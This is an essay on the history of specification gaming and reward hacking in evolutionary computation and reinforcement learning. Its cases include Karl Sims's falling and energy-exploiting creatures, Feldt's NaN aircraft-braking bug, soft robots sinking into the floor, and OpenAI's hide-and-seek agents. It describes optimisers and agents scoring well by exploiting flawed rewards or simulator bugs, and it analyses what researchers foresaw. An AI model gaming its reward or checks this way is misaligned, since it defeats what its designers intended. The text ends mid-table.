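# What Researchers Did and Did Not Foresee in the Exploits Found by Evolutionary Computation and Early Reinforcement Learning

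## Fitness, reward and what counts as a surprise

In evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning, a computer searches for a solution by trying many candidates and scoring them with a rule the programmer wrote. Since the 1990s, researchers in both fields have reported solutions that scored very well but were useless for the purpose of the experiment. Many said the results astonished them. It is harder to say whether they should have been astonished, because general warnings, such as those of the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the economist Charles Goodhart, are older than the experiments. The answer depends largely on how precisely someone must describe a failure in advance to count as having foreseen it.

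### How the two methods search

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps those that score best, over many generations. To find a gait for a legged robot, an engineer might represent each candidate as a list of numbers that sets when and how far each leg swings. The algorithm makes a hundred such lists at random and runs each one in a simulator, a program that computes how bodies move and collide, with approximations and sometimes bugs. It then measures how far each robot gets before it falls. That measurement is the fitness function, the automatic score that determines which candidates reproduce. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives this distance as the intuitive choice for a walking robot. Next, the algorithm copies the ten best lists ten times each, changes a few numbers at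 random in every copy, and starts again with the new hundred.

Each candidate *x* has a score *f*(*x*), and *w*(*x*) is how well *x* does what the engineer wants, in this case walking. Only *f* appears in the program, so nothing in this loop represents walking. Selection pushes *f* upwards from one generation to the next, and it pushes *w* upwards only to the extent that the two rise together. If a robot that makes one enormous leap and crashes covers more ground than a robot that takes three careful steps, it will leave more descendants.

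The outcome of evolution also depends on how common each kind of solution is. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light, to see whether evolution would find a well-known wiring in which each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. Many of their robots instead spun towards the light in eccentric loops. Lehman and colleagues report that controllers that produce spinning fill a very large part of the space of possible controllers, while the classical wiring needs a delicate balance and occupies a tiny part. The spinning robots did reach the light, so the spinning did not harm the experiment. But the same imbalance would also favour a worthless solution if that were the common and easy one.

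Digital evolution is the copying, variation and selection of programs or simulated organisms in a computer. Some digital evolution experiments have no explicit fitness function. Instead, self-copying programs compete for processor time and memory, and those that copy themselves fastest come to fill the machine. These experiments still have a criterion for which programs reproduce, and it may differ from what the experimenter hopes to study.

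Reinforcement learning is training in which an agent (the program that chooses the actions) tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. The reward function is the rule that turns what happens in the environment into that number. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the Lehman collection by some of the same people, use the example of a home robot that must put away a mug. It receives positive rewards for actions that bring the mug closer to the sink and negative ones for breaking it. If *R*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, training aims to raise the expected total over a run of *T* steps:

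*G* = *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₜ₌ₜₕₑ ₗₐₛₜ ₛₜₑₚ

where the last term is the reward at step *T*. At first the agent acts more or less at random. When a run of actions brings in more than usual, the training procedure makes those actions likelier in similar situations, and when it brings in less, it makes them rarer.

In an invented scoring scheme, the kitchen robot earns 1 point each time a mug lands in the sink and loses 5 for each breakage. If nothing breaks, putting all eight mugs from the table in the sink earns 8 points, while lifting one mug out and dropping it back in twenty times earns 20. A person told to tidy up would not consider doing this, but the training procedure compares only the totals, so it favors the repeated dropping.

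Real cases are similar. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red toy block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face, and left the blue block alone. They point out that a fuller reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. They blame the task specification, not the learning algorithm, which worked properly.

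### Exploits, classes of failure and specific forms

An exploit is behaviour that scores well on the fitness or reward function while defeating what the experimenter wanted. Krakovna and colleagues call the general phenomenon specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving its intended outcome. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call it reward hacking. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Skalse and colleagues define the idea formally, calling a reward function hackable when optimising it can lower the true reward, the quantity the designer really cares about.

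All these definitions refer to somebody's intention, so no one can identify an exploit from the program alone. If a researcher uses an old video game only to test whether an algorithm can raise a score, using a loophole is as good as any other method, and Krakovna and colleagues treat it in that setting as a sign of a capable algorithm. The same behaviour is an exploit if the researcher wants the algorithm to play the game properly.

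A class of failure is a general kind of exploit that can be described without knowing the particular system. A specific form is the particular exploit found in one system. An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A simulated arm has to open the lid of a box, put a ball inside and close the lid. The score is 1 if the ball is in the box at the end and 0 otherwise. After some training, the arm ignores the lid and throws the ball through the wall. This works because the simulator advances in steps of one fiftieth of a second and checks for collisions only at the end of each step. The ball is 4 centimetres across and the wall is 2 centimetres thick. At a little over 3 metres per second, the ball travels more than 6 centimetres in one step, so it can be wholly outside the box at one check and wholly inside at the next.

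| Description of the event | Who could have written it beforehand |
|---|---|
| The arm scored well without doing the task | Anyone who had read a general warning about literal objectives |
| It used an error in the simulated physics | Anyone who knew that simulators approximate |
| It moved an object so fast that the collision check missed it | A programmer of physics engines, who would know the fault as "tunnelling" |
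| It threw the ball through the side wall at just over 3 metres per second | Someone who had worked through this particular box, ball and time step |

All four descriptions are true of the same throw, and the designer may have foreseen the second but not the fourth. A designer who knows the class of exploit knows to watch recordings of the best runs and distrust sudden high scores. One who also knows the specific form knows to shorten the time step or thicken the wall.

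Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into cases where the reward itself is flawed and cases where the environment allows something the designer meant to forbid, but they acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy. In one of their examples, researchers were training teams of agents to fight small battles in the computer game *StarCraft II*. The agents ran out of the zone in which the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in computer player took over and fought fairly well. Dharna and colleagues classify this as a weakness of the environment because the researchers fixed it by changing the rules at the edge of the zone. They say they would have classified it as a flawed reward if the researchers had instead added a penalty for leaving. The class can therefore depend on how the problem was fixed, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on counts of cases by class.

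### The Lehman collection

Many of the best-known accounts from evolutionary computation come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, first posted in 2018 and published in *Artificial Life* in 2020. Its organisers, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, sent a call for anecdotes to digital evolution mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and selected 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. All the co-authors of a selected submission became co-authors of the article. Because the call asked for surprises, it would have brought in few accounts of experiments that went as planned.

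The organisers sorted the anecdotes into four rough categories:

- **Misspecified fitness functions**, where the score and the intention come apart. An evolved design for an optical system outperformed earlier solutions by a factor of two and respected every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.
- **Unintended debugging**, where the search brings an unknown bug to light. A simulated robot arm took five times as many generations as before to learn to reach a target. It turned out that a change to the simulator had disabled its main motor, and the arm was turning itself by whipping its elbow back and forth.
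- **Exceeded expectations**, where the solution is legitimate and better than the experimenter thought possible. Digital organisms followed a trail of nutrients with no means of sensing its end, so the experimenters expected even the best of them to overshoot by one step. One organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end.
- **Convergence with biology**, where the outcome resembles something in nature. Tom Ray expected perhaps years of tinkering before his world of self-copying programs, Tierra, did anything interesting. It produced parasites the first time it ran without crashing.

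Exploits belong mainly to the first two categories, so the figure of 32 is not a count of exploits. The step counter, for example, surprised its experimenters but was not an exploit. An exploit may also surprise nobody. By 2026, Dharna and colleagues could write that most experienced developers expect most reward functions to contain loopholes.

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those come from intuition, past experience or theory. They stress that surprise is part of the experimenter's subjective experience. They explain that an algorithm can surprise the person who wrote it by citing a well-known result in theoretical computer science, that for many programs no one can predict the outcome without running them. This result is a good reason to expect surprise at the specific form an exploit takes, but a much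 weaker excuse for surprise at a whole class of exploits, because a researcher can suspect a gap in a program's score without predicting its exact output.

Lehman and colleagues also warn readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable after learning that it happened. Most of the anecdotes are easy to understand once explained, so a reader may wonder how the experimenter missed something so plain. Lehman and colleagues ask for leeway on this account, and say they believe experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. The warning is fair, and experimenters do know best what they felt. But their surprise is poor evidence of what colleagues knew or what was in print at the time, and hindsight bias can distort an experimenter's memory as easily as a reader's judgement.

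### Why so few of these events reached print

Little has been published about these surprises, and Lehman and colleagues give three reasons. Surprise is subjective, and many scientists consider subjective experience out of place in a paper. The surprising behaviour was usually irrelevant to the research question or interfered with answering it, so the researchers fixed the bug and moved on. Papers also conventionally report the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones, and reviewers often enforce this.

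The same article describes such surprises as common knowledge among experienced researchers and "nowhere to be found in the academic literature", which makes it hard to establish what people foresaw. The second claim is a little too strong, since the article itself cites some published cases. But if the first is right, a failure's absence from the journals does not show that it was unknown, because researchers could have learned of it at a conference or in conversation. Lehman and colleagues also observe that more seasoned researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, although comical results in new experiments still surprise them.

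### What to ask of each case

The cases can be compared by asking four questions about each: what exactly the fitness or reward function rewarded, what the experimenters expected, what the system did, and who, if anyone, had written about this kind of failure beforehand and what they wrote.

The evidence for these answers varies in quality. A published warning has a date and wording that anyone can check. It proves that someone could describe the failure at that level of generality, but not that the experimenters had read it. An expectation stated in the original paper, or evident from the experiment's design, is the best guide to what the experimenter had in mind. A later recollection is often the only source for failed attempts that the paper left out, but years of retelling may have embellished it. The story of the *StarCraft II* agents is a later recollection. The team published its work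 in 2019, and Jakob Foerster's account of how rising rewards had misled them appeared in the 2026 collection.

A 2015 experiment by Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune illustrates these questions. They evolved neural networks (webs of simple computing units with adjustable connections) that were supposed to learn during their lifetime which objects were food and which were poison. Eating food raised a network's fitness, and eating poison lowered it. The researchers expected the networks to learn by associating each object with its effect. They foresaw that evolution might instead build the right answers into the networks from birth, so they randomly changed which objects were edible in every generation.

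High-scoring networks then appeared that had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could score well by reversing whatever had happened last. According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers were surprised and fixed the problem by randomising the order. This account of their surprise is a recollection, from an anthology that Clune helped to organise. The precaution against inborn answers is part of the experiment's design, and it shows that the three had thought about shortcuts in general and blocked one but missed another.

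## Karl Sims's virtual creatures, 1994

Karl Sims encountered several exploits while evolving simulated animals in the early 1990s, and in 1994 he published a warning about them. At the time he worked at Thinking Machines, a Massachusetts company that built the Connection Machine, a computer with many processors working in parallel. Sims recalled in an interview that he was the company's artist in residence, whose job was to show off the machine through simulations and graphics (Bauman, 2025, *Karl Sims & Alexander Mordvintsev on Merging Technology and Biology*).

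Sims was trying to solve a problem in computer animation. An animator who positions every limb by hand has full control, but the motion often looks physically wrong. Simulating the forces on a body gives convincing motion but makes the body hard to control. Sims used an evolutionary algorithm to find both the body and its controller. He wanted motion that looked physically right and was happy for it to look strange.

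### Bodies, controllers and scores

Each creature consists of rectangular blocks connected by joints. Its genes form a directed graph, which is a set of nodes linked by arrows. A node describes a block, including its size, its type of joint and how far the joint can bend. An arrow sets where the next block attaches. If several arrows lead to the same node, the creature grows several copies of that limb. Each node also contains a small network of computing units that reads the block's sensors and drives its joint, so each copy of a limb has its own copy of the controller.

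A typical population had 300 creatures. The program grew each one from its genes, placed it in a simulated world for perhaps ten seconds of virtual time, and scored it. The best fifth survived, and their offspring filled the remaining 240 places, with the highest scorers producing the most offspring. Sims ran many separate evolutions of 50 to 100 generations each. A run of 100 generations could involve about 30,000 trials and took around three hours on a machine with 32 processors.

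Sims scored walkers by their horizontal speed. He scored swimmers by the speed of their centre of mass, with two refinements discussed below. He scored jumpers by the greatest height reached by the lowest part of the body, so a creature got no credit for merely being tall. Peter Krčah later encountered that loophole when he scored jumpers by the height of their centre of gravity.

Sims inspected the most successful creatures from each evolution but did not watch most of these trials, remarking that watching every one would take too much patience. He also could not easily have found an exploit by reading a controller, since the method did not require anyone to understand how the controllers worked, which he considered one of its main benefits. He would therefore have noticed an exploit mostly as odd movement among the winners, although no account describes the moment when he noticed one.

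### Tall bodies that fell over

Lehman and colleagues, including Sims himself, recall that he had hoped the first attempts at evolving walking would produce clever limbs or snake-like motions. Instead the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they fell over at the start of the trial. Some added a somersault, which carried them further.

A rough calculation shows why falling scored well. If a rigid 10-metre pole topples without its foot slipping, its centre of mass moves from 5 metres above the foot to the ground 5 metres to the side. Over a ten-second trial, that is an average horizontal speed of half a metre per second. A creature one metre long would have to crawl half its length every second to match it, and a pole twice as tall would score twice as much. Crawling needs several joints working in the right order, whereas falling needs only height, which a random change to a single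 gene can add. As with the spinning robots of Watson and Ficici, the search found the easier solution first.

The simulated physics was correct throughout. A tall body holds potential energy, and the program gave each creature that energy by standing it upright at the start. The fault was in the score, which counted all horizontal movement as locomotion. Anyone who had asked which body would travel fastest without moving its joints could have worked out this exploit on paper.

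Sims changed the start of the trial so that the program first ran each creature with no friction and no muscle forces until its centre of mass stopped sinking, and only then began to measure its speed. In his technical paper of July 1994, he presents this as a routine instruction. He writes that in land environments it can be necessary to stop creatures from reaching high speeds "by simply falling over", and does not mention any failed runs.

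In a companion paper from the same year, creatures compete for a cube, and the one with the most control over it after eight seconds wins. Sims let each body settle before the contest and made every creature start behind a plane that slanted up and away from the cube, so that taller creatures had to start further back. He explains that this helps to prevent the "inelegant" strategy of falling onto the cube. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles writes in *The Power of Simulation* that very tall creatures had evolved and won this way before Sims added the rule. But she cites only the page where Sims describes the rule, and he does not report there that this happened. She may have heard the story from Nicholas Gessler, who had received the videotape from Sims and whom she thanks for many of the essay's ideas, or she may have inferred it from the design of the contest.

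Some of the finished competitors still fell despite the precautions. Sims describes creatures that reached out while falling forward and landed on top of the cube. He was also generous about what counted as walking and accepted creatures that rocked themselves along by wagging an appendage in the air, so the boundary between an odd gait and an exploit depended partly on his taste.

### Swimmers that gained energy from arithmetic

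The swimming exploit depended on a real error in the simulated physics. Lehman and colleagues report that the simulator at first used the Euler method, the simplest way of calculating motion step by step. The method worked well for ordinary movement, but errors could build up when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

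Let *h* be the length of one of the simulator's time steps. During a step, both the velocity of a block and the force on it change. The Euler method ignores these changes and uses the values from the start of the step for the whole of it:

new position = old position + *h* × old velocity

new velocity = old velocity + *h* × old acceleration

An invented example shows what goes wrong. A block of 1 kilogram is attached to a spring that pulls it back with 100 newtons for every metre of displacement. Someone pulls the block 0.1 metres to one side and lets go. The spring then holds ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 joules. Without friction, the block should swing back and forth for ever, and the energy of the spring and the block's motion together should stay at 0.5 joules. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, the Euler method gives these values instead:

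| Step | Position (m) | Velocity (m/s) | Total energy (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | 0.0000 | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 0.1000 | −0.1000 | 0.5050 |
| 2 | 0.0990 | −0.2000 | 0.5101 |
| 3 | 0.0970 | −0.2990 | 0.5152 |

The error is easiest to see in the first step. The old velocity is zero, so the block stays where it is and the spring keeps all its stored energy. But the spring also pulls on the block, which gains speed and therefore kinetic energy, even though the spring has lost none. The same error occurs less obviously at every later step.

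For any block on a spring, the algebra gives an exact rule. If *k* is the stiffness of the spring, *m* the mass of the block and *E* the total energy, then

*E*(new) = *E*(old) × (1 + *h*²*k*/*m*)

In the example, *h*²*k*/*m* is 0.01, so the energy grows by 1% per step. Over ten simulated seconds, the length of one of Sims's trials, it grows about 21,000-fold. With a spring one hundredth as stiff, the block swings ten times more slowly and its energy grows by only 0.01% per step, or about 11% over the trial. A programmer who tested the simulator on slow movements could easily have judged it good enough. But evolution was selecting for speed, so it favoured the fast movements that the method simulated least accurately.

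The rule also suggests why the twitching parts were small, since a lighter block has a smaller *m* and therefore a larger gain. In Sims's published system, a joint's maximum strength also depends on the largest cross-section of the two blocks it connects, so a tiny block hinged to a big one could move with the big one's strength. If the early version had the same limit, small parts could easily have twitched violently. The spring is also plausible, because joints in the published system push back like springs when they bend beyond their limits.

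A creature could turn this energy into speed only by pushing against something. Sims simulated water by turning off gravity and adding a resistance to the motion of each exposed surface, proportional to the surface's area and speed. A part with too much energy would push too hard against this resistance. The resistance would also drain energy, so the creature would gain speed this way only if the error added energy faster than the water removed it.

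By the time he published, Sims was using a Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, which calculates the forces several times within each step, estimates its own error and shortens the step when the error is too large. For the block in the example, a fourth-order method of this kind changes the energy by less than one part in ten million per step. Sims does not mention the Euler method in the paper or explain why he chose Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg. Lehman and colleagues say only that he patched the exploits, but changing the integrator is the obvious way to patch this one.

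### Jumpers that hit themselves

A third exploit appeared when Sims selected for jumping. Lehman and colleagues describe a bug in the collision-handling code that threw a creature into the air if it knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way.

This is impossible in real physics because two colliding parts of a body push on each other equally in opposite directions, so the collision cannot move the body's centre of mass. To use invented numbers, suppose the program should give one part 3 units of upward momentum and the other 3 units of downward momentum, but a coding mistake gives the other only 2. The creature as a whole then gains 1 unit of upward momentum, and it can gain more by repeating the collision.

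Two other accounts describe something similar. In a December 1997 mailing-list message, *The cube-alife is Karl Sims'*, Witham (1997) recalled a bug that let creatures gain momentum by clacking two parts together, and added that this was how Sims found the bug. Hayles describes creatures that grew paddles and moved by hitting themselves with them, because of an error in how the program conserved momentum. Neither writer took part in the project, and Witham gives no source. Hayles also has the creatures travelling, whereas in the 2018 account they jump, so there may have been one bug or two. But Witham's message shows that the story of creatures exposing a collision bug dates back to at least 1997, more than twenty years before Lehman and colleagues published.

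The published simulator shortens the time step when blocks sink too far into each other, and it gives a score of zero to any creature whose parts overlap at the start and cannot be pushed apart. Overlapping parts are an obvious source of free energy, because the program must force them apart. Sims does not give this as his reason and only calls such creatures "inappropriate".

### Forecast or lesson learned

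Sims ends his description of the simulator by warning that it must be reasonably accurate. He writes that any bugs that leak energy, or even round-off errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He adds that this can be a "lazy and often amusing" way to debug a physics program, though not necessarily the most practical. The companion paper repeats the passage almost word for word.

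Sims seems to have been mostly reporting what had already happened to him, although the warning sounds like a prediction when read by itself. It would be odd to call a way of debugging "often amusing" without having seen it work. According to Lehman and colleagues, the problems with the Euler method and the collision bug came first, then the patches, then the creatures that Sims went on to show. On *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), the web page for a four-minute film of the results, Sims also points visitors to a reel of bloopers, which he describes as outtakes where "unexpected methods of cheating were discovered". The page has a 1994 copyright notice but may have been expanded since, so "unexpected" could be a later description. Still, it is his own word, and it fits the 2018 account's description of hopes for clever limbs.

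It is harder to establish what Sims expected before he ran the first evolution. He started with the Euler method, which suggests that he did not yet think small errors would matter much, but this is weak evidence because programmers often begin with the simplest method and intend to replace it. Sims cites no earlier source for the warning. He cites three earlier projects that had used optimisation to make two-dimensional stick figures move, but does not report whether they had the same problem.

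Sims's warning about round-off error may have been a real forecast, since none of the accounts describes one of his creatures exploiting it. Round-off error comes from storing numbers with a limited number of digits, unlike the error in the Euler method, which would occur even with perfect arithmetic. Sims seems to have generalized from his experience to a related fault that he had not yet met.

How Sims came to know of the problem hardly matters for anyone who built such a system after July 1994, because the warning was by then in print in the proceedings of a major computer graphics conference. Its general description was accurate: if the simulated physics contains an error that yields energy, evolution will find it. But it did not tell readers to look for specific forms such as twitching fins or colliding corners, and because the paper leaves out the Euler method, they could not have known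 from it which choice had caused trouble. The warning also does not cover falling over, which needed no error in the physics.

Surprise was also one of Sims's aims. He told Bauman that generating "new and unexpected results" had always been a passion of his, and that evolutionary algorithms can invent things "you wouldn't have thought of or predicted". He did not discuss the exploits in that interview, but someone who hopes for unexpected gaits will be less troubled by an unexpected fall than an engineer who needs a working robot, and may remember it more fondly.

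Sims built two more precautions into the swimming score. He measured a creature's greatest distance from its starting point, so that straight swimming would score better than circling. He also gave extra weight to speed in the final phase of the trial, so that a creature could not win with one strong push at the start followed by a long glide. Sims does not say whether he thought of circling and gliding in advance or changed the score after watching creatures do them. The paper's tone doesn't settle this, because he presents the rule against falling over in the same matter-of-fact way, and only the 2018 account made clear that he added that rule after failed runs.

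## Simulator exploits after Sims, from aircraft braking to hide-and-seek

Researchers kept running into simulator bugs for at least 25 years after Sims published his warning. Some may never have seen it, since they did not work in computer graphics. But two others rebuilt Sims's system from his description, and more cited his paper.

### Aircraft brakes that used no energy

To make software more reliable, engineers sometimes run several versions of a program together, so that the others can outvote one that fails. This works only if the versions fail on different inputs, and human teams with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. Robert Feldt, a software researcher at Chalmers University of Technology, tried to get more varied versions from genetic programming, a kind of evolutionary algorithm in which the candidates are computer programs (*Generating diverse software versions with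 genetic programming*, 1998).

Feldt's programs had to stop aircraft on a runway. Each aircraft hooked a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program set the drums' brake pressure, choosing a new value every 10 metres. Feldt (1999) lists the requirements in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*: the aircraft had to stop within 335 metres, the pilot could not undergo more than 2.8 g, and the forces on the cable and the hook had to stay within limits. A simulator calculated each landing, and every broken limit added a penalty, so a perfect program scored zero. An aircraft arriving at the top speed of 100 metres per second needs an average deceleration of about 1.5 g to stop in time. That leaves some room below 2.8 g, but the same program had to handle aircraft weighing from 4 to 25 tonnes.

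Feldt expected evolution to need many generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, who include Feldt, nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once in 1997 and braked even heavy bombers very efficiently. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator. Feldt (2002), in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*, adds that the whole population soon used the same trick, and that he easily spotted the fault once he traced a single simulated landing.

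The two accounts differ on what the fault was. Lehman and colleagues describe an overflow, in which the programs produced numbers too large to store. These rolled over to zero, so the simulator calculated almost no force on the aircraft or the pilot. Feldt wrote in 2002 that the programs returned "not-a-number", the value computers use for results such as zero divided by zero, and that the simulator failed to handle it. His own account deserves more weight because he wrote it only five years after the event.

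Both accounts may still describe the same fault. The programs used floating-point numbers, which do not roll over in Java, the simulator's language. A result that is too large becomes infinity, and infinity minus infinity gives NaN ("not a number"). Testing whether NaN is greater than an ordinary number always returns false. A simulator that penalizes forces greater than 360 kilonewtons would therefore not penalize a force of NaN, and one that keeps the aircraft rolling while its speed is greater than zero would end the landing as soon as the speed became NaN. Neither account gives this much detail, but this mechanism would explain how a program could stop a bomber without using any energy.

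Feldt fixed the fault, reviewed the simulator for similar ones and restarted the experiment. His department already had a version of the simulator in C. A person writing a brake controller would rarely make it return not-a-number, so ordinary use might never have exposed the fault.

In the 1998 paper, Feldt says the environment that scores the programs must be free of errors, because it is a "single point of failure" for all the programs. The journal received the paper in July 1998, after the incident, so his warning, like Sims's, was probably a lesson from experience rather than a forecast. In 2002 he wrote that other researchers in evolutionary computation had had similar experiences but few reported them, and he quoted one of them, Peter Bentley, who said much the same. These remarks, made sixteen years before the Lehman collection, support its claim that people in the field knew about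 such exploits without publishing them.

Evolution had exposed a fault in the simulator by accident, so Feldt tried using it to look for faults in other software. He designed a workbench that searches for tests in which a program behaves in ways its developer has not yet seen. If the developer judges the behaviour to be right, the test becomes part of the program's specification. Feldt's doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), reports that a prototype found faults in both a piece of software and its specification. Other researchers had already used evolutionary algorithms to generate test data, but Lehman and colleagues note that later writers counted Feldt's work among the important early contributions to search-based software engineering, which applies search algorithms to testing and other software tasks.

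He had also begun to use evolved programs to question requirements. None of the 400 brake controllers in his 1999 study exceeded the limit on the cable, so he suggested that a weaker, cheaper cable might be enough.

### What Taylor and Massey told builders in 2001

Tim Taylor and Colm Massey certainly knew Sims's work, because they rebuilt his system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000. At the time they worked for MathEngine, a company with a commercial physics engine, a ready-made simulator that other programmers can build into their own software. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* (2001) describes the project and reviews similar work by others.

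Taylor and Massey's creatures sometimes exploded. Evolution produced movements too forceful and fast for the physics engine to resolve at its time step of 0.05 seconds, and the numerical errors grew until the body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey had already tried to limit the forces on the joints, but this did not prevent the explosions. They therefore counted the engine's warnings of instability for each creature and aborted the trial when the count passed a threshold. They also checked throughout for impossibly high speeds, and aborted the trial if a creature had already blown apart. An explosion could count as fast movement under a score based on distance, although they do not report that any creature won this way.

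Taylor and Massey warned that every physics engine they had used had weaknesses in some situations, that evolution "will almost inevitably" encounter them, and that checks like theirs would probably be necessary with any engine. They were describing their own employer's product, which makes the admission more credible, though they added that a newer version was much more stable. Sims had given the same warning about simulators in general, but Taylor and Massey extended it to engines that somebody else had written and tested, and told readers what to check. The makers of *NERO*, a video game released in 2005, had a similar problem during development. Their evolving robots learned to wiggle up vertical walls that they were supposed to walk around, because of a little-known bug in the Torque engine.

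The scores caused as much trouble as the physics. When Taylor and Massey rewarded swimmers for the distance their centre of mass travelled, many populations settled on creatures that gave one strong push and then drifted to a halt. Sims had published a remedy for this, which was to give extra weight to speed near the end of the trial. Taylor and Massey tried it and it helped somewhat, but populations still got stuck fairly often. A creature with one good push beat almost everything else in the early generations, and small mutations rarely made it push repeatedly.

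Other swimmers started out folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved the centre of mass without any swimming. Taylor and Massey tried alternatives, such as scoring a creature by whichever body part had moved least. They concluded that, whatever the scoring rule, there often seemed to be a way to score well without doing what the designers had hoped for. They thought a sufficiently detailed rule could presumably exclude every unwanted behaviour, but they had wanted to set a brief, general goal and let evolution work out the rest.

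### A jumping score that failed twice

Peter Krčah ran into this difficulty when he evolved creatures to jump, in work he published in 2008 and Lehman and colleagues recount. Krčah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few produced tall towers that stood still. If the centre of gravity of a 15-centimetre creature is halfway up, a 7-centimetre jump raises it to 14.5 centimetres. Any evenly built tower taller than 29 centimetres has a higher centre of gravity than that without moving.

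Krčah changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A tower that stands still scores almost nothing on this measure. The new results surprised him because some creatures were extremely tall, yet their jumps had improved nearly tenfold. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up as the body turned over. If the tenfold improvement is relative to the earlier jumps of 7 centimetres, the foot needed to rise nearly 70 centimetres, and a pole of about that length is enough.

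Both exploits came from the score and not from the simulated physics, as with Sims's walkers that fell over. The jumping measure in Sims's paper differs from Krčah's repaired score only in the part of the body it tracks. Krčah followed a single block chosen at the start, while Sims used the lowest part of the body, which on the plain reading means whichever part is lowest at each moment.

| What the score measures | Tall tower standing still | Somersaulting pole |
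|---|---|---|
| Greatest height of the centre of gravity (Krčah's first score) | High | High |
| Greatest height of the block that started lowest (Krčah's repaired score) | Near zero | About the length of the pole |
| Greatest height of whichever part is lowest at the time (Sims) | Near zero | Depends on how much of the turn happens in mid-air |

Sims's measure is stricter because it gives the pole no score once its head is on the ground, however high the foot is. But a creature could still score without jumping. A falling body drops only about 5 centimetres in the first tenth of a second, so a tall creature that pulled up long, light legs in that time would briefly have every part well off the ground. Measuring how far the centre of gravity rises above its starting height would rule out the tower, the pole and the pulled-up legs, but it would reward a creature that began in a crouch and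 then stood up.

Krčah was building on Sims's work, so he could have used the published measure, and Lehman and colleagues do not explain why he didn't. His first repair dealt with the towers he had seen, but he had not examined its assumption that the lowest block would stay lowest. William Punch had a similar experience when he helped physicists search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their energy model to forbid this, but the next results broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

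### Robots small enough to sink into the floor

Nick Cheney and colleagues (2013) evolved soft robots made of small cubic cells, some of which acted as muscle. Their simulator saved computing time by adjusting the length of its time step. It used short steps for robots with many cells, which it treated as harder to simulate accurately, and long steps for robots with few cells.

In response, the robots evolved to have only a few cells. With such long steps, the bottom cells could sink into the ground between collision checks. The program then pushed them back out, which added energy to the robot. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

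Suppose a cell hits the ground at 1 metre per second. With a time step of one thousandth of a second, it can sink at most 1 millimetre into the ground before the program detects the overlap, but with a step ten times as long, it can sink 1 centimetre. If the program pushes the cell out with a spring-like force, the energy it adds grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step can add up to a hundred times as much.

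The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed the calculation of the time step. The raised minimum size shows the problem most clearly, because the accuracy of the physics depended on the number of cells, which evolution controlled. Sims's published simulator had also varied its time step, but it shortened the step when blocks sank too far into each other, so a creature could not have made the simulation coarser that way. Sims had warned that evolution would find inaccuracies in a simulator, as had Taylor and Massey, but none of them had warned that it might make the simulator less accurate. Lehman and colleagues call the outcome unanticipated, and the surprise is easier to understand here than in Krčah's case.

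### Hide-and-seek

The best-known later case comes from reinforcement learning. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents were trained to play hide-and-seek. The researchers wanted to see whether competition alone would lead agents to use objects as tools. Each time one team found a successful strategy, the other would have a reason to develop a counter-strategy.

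In each game, one to three hiders and one to three seekers play in a square area with randomly placed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. An agent can move, grab an object in front of it, or lock an object in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game, or episode, lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders get a reward of 1 if all of them are hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents also get −10 if they go too far outside the 18-metre play area. They get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

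The strategies appeared in a fixed order. In the table below, the first five episode counts come from the paper and the last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, whose reporter interviewed the researchers.

| Strategy | Episodes so far | What the researchers expected |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders run and seekers chase | From early on | Predicted |
| Hiders build forts from boxes and walls and lock them | About 25 million | Predicted |
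| Seekers move ramps to the forts and jump in | About 100 million | Not surprised |
| Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there | About 110 million | Not surprised, and believed this was the last stage |
| Seekers ride on top of boxes to the forts | 380 million | Surprised |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 million | Surprised that there was a further stage |

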